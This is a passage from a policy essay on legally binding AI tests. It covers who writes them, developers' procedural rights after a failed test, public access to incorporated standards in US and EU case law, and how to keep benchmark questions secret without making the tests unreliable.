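| Anyone affected may take part | OpenAI organised the review of the tasks and selected the final set |
| No single interest dominates | A company that sells coding models led the work |
| The public can comment on a draft | No public comment period was required before release |
| The authors answer objections | Users could report a faulty task, but OpenAI had no duty to reply |
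| Members vote on the result | Three engineers reviewed each candidate task; no balanced committee voted on the benchmark |
| Anyone affected can appeal | No outside body could hear an appeal; OpenAI audited the benchmark itself in 2026 |

OpenAI was publishing a research tool, so none of this was improper. A comment period might have caught some of the flaws, since a rival whose correct repair failed a hidden check would have had good reason to complain. But publishing the tasks for comment could also have made it easier for models to memorise the answers. And a committee can agree on a bad test, as happened with the NFPA's weak standard for grain elevators.

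Mueller and Yoo disagree with Abdu and Jacobs about whose knowledge and consent should count. Mueller and Yoo emphasise the people closest to the technology. Abdu and Jacobs ask who gave those people authority over questions such as fairness, which better engineering can't settle. Mueller and Yoo's argument is strong for voluntary standards, because companies can compare competing standards and abandon one that works badly. Companies lose that freedom when a law requires a particular standard. The case for private standards is therefore weakest for the tests that would bind people most strictly, unless a public authority reviews the resulting standard and can reject it.

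JTC 21 also casts doubt on the claim of speed. The committee includes many of the interests that Abdu and Jacobs want to hear from, and it missed its deadlines. The small groups of companies that began writing standards in the 1980s worked faster partly because they excluded most of those interests. A sensible compromise would require full consensus only for the fixed parts of a test and let a smaller group replace the questions.

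### What a developer that fails should be owed

Even if a fair committee writes a test, a laboratory can apply it badly. If a failed test keeps a product off the market, the developer has a strong claim to an explanation and a chance to challenge the result.

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government. The Constitution doesn't normally apply to a private tester acting on its own, but some courts, including a federal appeals court in *Thomas M. Cooley Law School v. American Bar Association* (2006), have held that private accreditation bodies with public influence must still use fair procedures.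 A statute that gave the dose test legal force could avoid uncertainty about what procedures a tester owes by listing the developer's rights.

Before the test, the developer should first be told which edition applies, how the tester will set up the model, and how many attempts it gets. After a failure, it should receive written reasons. EU law already requires some of this for government decisions. Under its market surveillance rules, an authority that wants to restrict a product must give its grounds and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

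People need more than a score to challenge a decision based on it. Houston's school district scored its teachers using a private company's formula for estimating how much their students had learned, and could dismiss those with low scores. The company kept the formula secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. In 2017, a federal judge allowed their due-process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find or correct errors. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

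A developer that fails the dose test should see the questions its model got wrong, the model's replies and the grader's reasons. The tester could then retire those questions so that the developer couldn't train a model on them. If the test concerned chemical weapons, an independent expert with a security clearance could inspect the evidence instead of the developer. The developer would learn less, but somebody outside the testing organisation would have checked the result.

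If the developer can ignore the first result, a retest helps weak models more than good ones, even though it seems a fair way to protect good models from bad luck. The figures below compare two models, with true accuracies of 98.6% and 97.5%, on fresh sets of 500 questions with a pass mark of 98%.

| Retest rule | Chance that the 98.6% model passes | Chance that the 97.5% model passes |
|---|---|---|
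| No retest | 90% | 29% |
| One retest, and only the new score counts | 99% | 50% |
| One retest, and the two scores count together | 97% | 34% |

Under the last rule, a model that failed the first time would need at least 980 correct answers out of 1,000 across both tests. Most good models that failed through bad luck would then pass, along with few extra weak ones. Like those in the other rows, these figures assume that errors are independent and that the two sets of questions are equally hard. If the tester made a clear mistake, such as testing the wrong version of the model, it should discard the first score.

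Drug regulation has a similar rule. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal judge held that a drug company had to investigate why a batch failed and couldn't just retest it until it passed. An AI developer might try to get repeated retests by making tiny changes to its model and submitting it as a new product, so the AI testing rule should treat near-identical versions as one model.

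An appeal should go to people who played no part in the original test. Specialists could decide complaints that the tester didn't follow its instructions or that the grader rejected a correct answer. A public agency should decide complaints that the test itself doesn't measure what the law requires, because those are disputes about the rule, and a court should be able to review the agency's decision. The EU AI Act already requires an appeal procedure for decisions by the private certifiers that assess some high-risk systems.

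The law must also say whether the developer can sell the model during an appeal. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize 47 barrels of poultry without a prior hearing because the city considered the meat rotten and people might have eaten it. The owner could sue afterwards. By the same reasoning, a hospital should not use a drug-dosing model that failed its test while the appeal is pending, but a model that failed a test of polite customer service could probably stay on sale. If sales stop during an appeal, the appeal should be decided within weeks, since a developer may replace its model within months and win a ruling about a product it no longer sells.

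Developers would use these rights only to overturn failures, and nobody at the hearing would have a reason to complain that a dangerous model had passed. A hospital, a patient group or a competitor should be able to challenge a pass if it has evidence that the tester made a mistake. A competitor should have to show its evidence to the agency before it can hold up a sale.

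## Can the public read the tests that bind it?

A patient group can't challenge a model's pass unless it can find out what the test required. Few people dispute that citizens should be able to read the laws they have to obey, but many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies of their standards. ASTM, which wrote the toy standard, gets about 70% of its revenue this way. If standards were free to read once they became law, someone else might have to pay for writing them.

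Publishing an AI test can also make it less reliable, because a model trained on the questions may learn only the answers. A boiler code does not have this problem, since a manufacturer who reads it learns how to build a safer boiler.

### "Reasonably available" in the United States

US law requires a document incorporated into a regulation to be reasonably available to the people it affects, but it doesn't have to be free. In 2012, a group led by law professors asked the Office of the Federal Register to require free online access. The Office refused in 2014, though it now makes agencies summarise each document and explain how people can get it. Anyone can inspect a copy in Washington. Several standards bodies also let people read some standards online, but not print or download them.

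Costs add up when one standard depends on others. If a standard cost $60 and required compliance with ten others at the same price, reading the full set would cost $660. That is a minor expense for a large company but could be a burden for a small workshop or an injured worker.

### From *Veeck* to *UpCodes*

Peter Veeck bought a model building code from the private body that wrote it and posted it on his website as the law of two small towns that had adopted it. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled nine to six that a model code enters the public domain when it becomes law. But the majority distinguished model codes, which private bodies write for governments to enact, from standards that a law merely refers to.

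Most later disputes have concerned the second kind of document. The Supreme Court's decision in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) didn't settle them either. As LawNext explains, the ruling denied copyright to works that officials create as part of their duties, and the members of ASTM's committees aren't officials.

Courts have instead relied on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that had posted hundreds of their standards online. After ten years of litigation, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2023 that posting 184 standards incorporated into law was fair use.

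In April 2024, UpCodes, a company that runs a searchable library of building codes, began posting ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium. Philadelphia had adopted the International Building Code, which required compliance with those standards. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to remove the standards while the lawsuit continued. The trial court refused, and the Third Circuit upheld that refusal on 7 April 2026. The Third Circuit's opinion, published on FindLaw as *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, considers the four factors that Congress listed for fair use.

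**The purpose of the copying** favoured UpCodes. UpCodes publishes the standards to show what the law is, whereas ASTM's purpose is to tell industry about current best practice. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, but UpCodes displayed the older editions because the building code had adopted them. The company sells extra tools to subscribers, but anyone with a free account can read the standards, so the court gave little weight to its commercial motive.

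**The nature of the work** strongly favoured UpCodes, because copyright protects factual writing less than fiction.

**The amount copied** was reasonable in the court's view because the building code had adopted the standards in full. Posting them in full, as UpCodes did, would normally have counted against it. The court also allowed UpCodes to copy appendices that were not mandatory. For example, one standard says that the wall of a steel pipe pile may be at most 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness, and a non-mandatory appendix lists the resulting minimum thicknesses.

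**The effect on the market** was unclear. Free copies could replace paid ones, but ASTM had not shown how much of its income came from standards incorporated into law, or how many subscribers it had lost. Sales of an individual standard also fell sharply once ASTM issued a newer edition of it. The court weighed any loss against the benefit of free access to the law for residents, officials and reporters as well as builders.

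Three factors therefore favoured UpCodes and one favoured neither side. The court held only that UpCodes would probably win on fair use, and the trial court could still reach a different result with more evidence about ASTM's losses. Some summaries make the ruling sound stronger than it was. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) describes the first three factors as "strongly favoring" fair use, but the court used that description only for the second. KAN's *The end of the "paywall" for standards?*, from the German commission that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, reports that private standards largely lose their copyright when they enter state law, which the court didn't decide.

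### The standards bodies' objections

Copyright owners object most strongly to the idea that UpCodes had a different purpose. Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* points out that the company copied the standards word for word and offered them to the same engineers and builders who buy them from ASTM. It argues that any business could excuse piracy by describing its mission as a public service. It also argues that the court underestimated ASTM's losses, because ASTM sells a subscription to more than 2,300 construction standards.

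The comparison with ordinary piracy is weak because films, unlike these standards, aren't legally binding. The point about subscriptions is better, and the court agreed that it needed more evidence because it didn't know whether the package included the outdated editions that UpCodes had posted. In the Public.Resource.Org case, however, the standards bodies had years to show harm and couldn't produce an economic analysis that did so. ASTM's sales had risen while the nonprofit was posting ASTM's standards.

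ANSI's *Use of Standards in Regulation* warns that without this income, standards bodies might update some standards less often or stop altogether. It also lists ways for agencies to use private standards without incorporating them. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps a list of standards that medical device makers can use to support their applications. The Environmental Protection Agency requires fuel tanks to follow a code from "a nationally recognized association or independent testing laboratory", but doesn't specify which code.

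These methods would make it harder to argue that a standard is itself the law. But a company would still need to buy the document to know what the agency accepts, and the public could lose the guarantee that incorporated documents are reasonably available. The Illinois requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted" standards already has this weakness.

ASTM, the NFPA and other standards bodies support the Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress. It would let them keep their copyright in a standard incorporated into law if they made the incorporated parts free for anyone to read online. A majority of the House voted for the bill in July 2024, but it failed because the House was using a fast procedure that required two-thirds. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

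The bill would let people read a standard for free, but someone who wanted to post a searchable copy beside the local building code could still need permission. They could perhaps still claim fair use, but they would find it harder to argue that copying was necessary if an official version was already free.

### The European rulings on access

In 2018, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys, and the fourth described a test for nickel released from coated objects. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

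The Court of Justice reversed that decision in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P) in March 2024. It relied on its earlier ruling in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Lawyers for the two groups predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC read the judgment more narrowly. Their *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the Court had not taken away their copyright.

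Both could be right, because the case concerned a request for documents. The Court could order the Commission to disclose the standards without deciding who could reproduce them.

The dispute over cigarettes raised a different question, whether an unpublished test binds people at all. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that the ISO methods for measuring smoke bound manufacturers but not the public, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal (Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes*). The Dutch foundation that had brought the case could then argue for a more realistic test, and it won in Rotterdam later that year.

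Four years later, in April 2026, the foundation lost that argument. It had obtained the ISO standards by then, and the Court held that people who have had access to the official text can't demand another method just because the EU never published it. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* complains that getting access therefore bound the foundation to the test it was challenging. The complaint is understandable, but the right to read a law doesn't include the right to have a bad law replaced. The foundation could now use the text to show legislators what was wrong with the method.

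The same judgment strengthened everyone else's right to read the standards. The Court of Justice of the EU said in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that access to them must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must also pay for this access, particularly if the standards are under copyright. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment, again noting that it did not change copyright.

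ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, want to limit these rulings. Many European standards reproduce international ones, and in September 2024 the Commission granted requests for access to some standards that belong to the two bodies. They sued the Commission that December (T-631/24). According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them, considered whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards, and assessed the harm to international relations. The lawsuit matters for AI because the Commission's request for AI Act standards allows CEN and CENELEC to borrow from ISO.

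### Reading a standard and copying it

The American and European cases had similar practical results but different legal reasoning. Only *Veeck* held that a private text loses copyright protection when it becomes law.

| Decision | What it lets people do | What it decided about copyright |
|---|---|---|
| *Veeck* (2002) | Copy a model code that a government has enacted | The enacted code is in the public domain |
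| *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) | Post incorporated standards online without charge | Posting them is fair use, even if copyright survives |
| *ASTM v. UpCodes* (2026) | Keep similar copies online while the lawsuit continues | Posting them is probably fair use |
| *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) | Obtain four harmonised standards from the Commission | Nothing |
| The cigarette ruling (2026) | Read the ISO methods free of charge | Nothing |

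The European rulings are less helpful to people who need to copy a standard than to those who only need to read it. A shopkeeper checking whether a toy is legal only needs to read the standard, but a company building it into software, or a campaigner publishing it with criticisms, also needs a right to copy it. DIN, the German standards body, lets visitors read free standards online but charges them to download or print. CEN and CENELEC (2025) similarly endorse "free readability" while defending copyright.

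### Who pays when reading is free

Free access may cost European standards bodies less than some people argue. KAN's article reports that only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards in early 2026, about 14%, were harmonised. DIN had put 446 of those online, and its publishing arm had not yet seen any financial harm. Harmonised standards may sell better than the rest, though, so their share of sales could be well above 14%.

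Slovenia has started funding free access to standards with tax revenue. The British, French and Spanish standards bodies already earn most of their income from certification, test marks and training. They therefore depend less on selling standards, but they have a conflict of interest, because a body that sells certificates can profit from writing a standard that makes certification hard to avoid. DIN has stayed out of certification to remain neutral. It is trying sponsorship by ministries and trade associations, as well as an AI assistant that answers questions about standards. However, a trade association might sponsor only the standards it likes.

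In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standards that would require free access, through dedicated online repositories, to standards developed under EU law (EUbusiness). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to standards, and its effect on the use of international standards, among the problems that led to the proposal. Letting the Commission write its own rules might not solve the access problem, because copyright remains unresolved for these too, according to *Common Specifications* by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board.

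Public money seems the fairest way to fund a standard that everyone must obey, and the cigarette ruling already gives some support for this. Public funding would also give governments more influence over private committees, so the payment should not depend on a standard's content.

### Why publishing an AI test can spoil it

Publishing the questions in the dose test would let every hospital see what a pass means. It would also let developers train on them, either deliberately or by accident when collecting web pages. A model that is right 97% of the time has about an 11% chance of reaching the 98% pass mark on 500 questions it has not seen. If it has memorised the answers to half of the test, its chance rises to about 87%, although it is no safer for patients.

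In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested whether publishing a benchmark inflates models' scores on it. They wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark, and kept them private. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference. Publication therefore inflates only some scores, and a regulator needs a fresh set of questions to tell which ones.

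Other tests are dangerous to publish because they can reveal hazardous information. A question about how to stabilise a nerve agent can reveal which step matters, and the marking guide may contain the answer. WMDP, a public benchmark of more than 3,600 questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, had its most sensitive material removed before release. The remaining questions measure related knowledge, so a regulator would have to infer how much a model knows about the steps left out.

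The "reasonably available" requirement and fair use both make it hard to keep test questions secret. If an agency incorporated the entire dose test, people would have to be able to obtain the questions, and a website could cite *UpCodes* in defence of posting all 500. The agency could instead leave the questions out of the regulation and incorporate only the method, which would specify the subjects, difficulty, scoring and pass mark. States license lawyers and doctors using exams whose questions candidates can't see in advance, though candidates are entitled to know what the exam covers and how the examiners mark it. The agency could point to these exams if a developer objected that the questions decide who passes and are therefore part of the law.

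Tests for AI are also harder to keep secret than tests for people. Many models run only on their developer's computers, so a tester reveals each question to the developer by asking it. The tester would need a contract that forbids the developer to store the questions, or a copy of the model to run on its own machines.

### Ways to keep questions secret and still check the test

A law could publish the method in every case and still handle the questions in different ways.

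| Arrangement | What a developer can check | What a court can check | What a citizen can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private tester keeps the questions secret | The method, sample questions and, after a failure, the replies marked wrong | The whole test, under an order that keeps it confidential | Whether the method is sensible, but not whether the questions follow it |
| The tester retires questions and then publishes them | Everything, but only after the result | Everything, in open court once the questions are public | Everything, some months late |
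| A regulator holds the questions and never publishes them | The method and a general explanation of the result | The evidence, with help from experts who have security clearance | The method, the overall result and any independent review |

Test questions that a private tester keeps secret are the easiest to reuse, but their flaws can go unnoticed for years. Outsiders found faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because its tasks were public. A secret test needs a substitute for that scrutiny, such as an independent expert who inspects a random sample. If 25 of the 500 dose questions were flawed, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The tester should also keep the questions from all developers, so that none gains an advantage like OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

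American courts have some experience with secret tests. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a union wanted to see an electricity company's aptitude tests after employees had failed them. The company offered to show the tests to a psychologist chosen by the union. The Supreme Court held that the labour board could not make the company hand the tests directly to the union. A hospital that challenged an AI model's passing result could similarly appoint an expert to read the test questions without revealing them.

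The public learns far more if questions are retired and then published. In 1979, New York passed a law requiring college admissions test companies to release questions and answers after the exam. The organisation behind the medical school entrance exam fought the law in court, partly because it reused its questions. Cost is the main objection for AI tests as well. Writing and checking four new sets of 500 dose questions a year, at $200 per question, would cost $400,000, or $20,000 per model if 20 models took the test.

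A tester could also prove that it had published the real questions. Before testing, it would post a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of questions. The code would reveal nothing useful about the questions. After the tester published the file, anyone could recalculate the code, and a mismatch would show that the tester had changed the file.

Test questions about chemical weapons would still be dangerous if they were published later, so a regulator should keep them secret permanently. The public would then depend on officials who may have reasons to hide a mistake. A second government institute, perhaps from another country, could repeat part of the test and publish whether it got the same result. That would be much weaker than public scrutiny, but it would still catch a regulator that had misgraded the answers. Dose questions contain nothing dangerous, so the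 ministry would have little reason to keep them secret once it had stopped using them.

### Who decides what to black out

What the public can read depends partly on the rules for redaction. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets developers redact parts of their required public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Redaction is also an issue under SB 813, for the benchmarks and methods that independent verifiers submit to a state agency. A verifier might reasonably hide its questions, but if it also hid its pass mark, nobody outside the agency could tell what its approval meant.

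Trade secrecy is the weakest of these reasons for withholding a test that has legal force. A pass mark that determines whether hospitals may buy a model is a public rule, whoever wrote it, unlike a developer's training methods, which it can reasonably keep private. SB 53 also lets the company that benefits from a redaction make the first decision about what to redact. The Illinois law adds a check by letting the auditor read the unredacted documents, though it isn't the auditor's job to decide whether the public should see them.

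A better rule would list what nobody may redact: the test method, the pass mark, the number of attempts, the version of the model and the result. Everything else could stay secret for a fixed period, after which the tester would have to publish it or persuade the agency that it was still dangerous.
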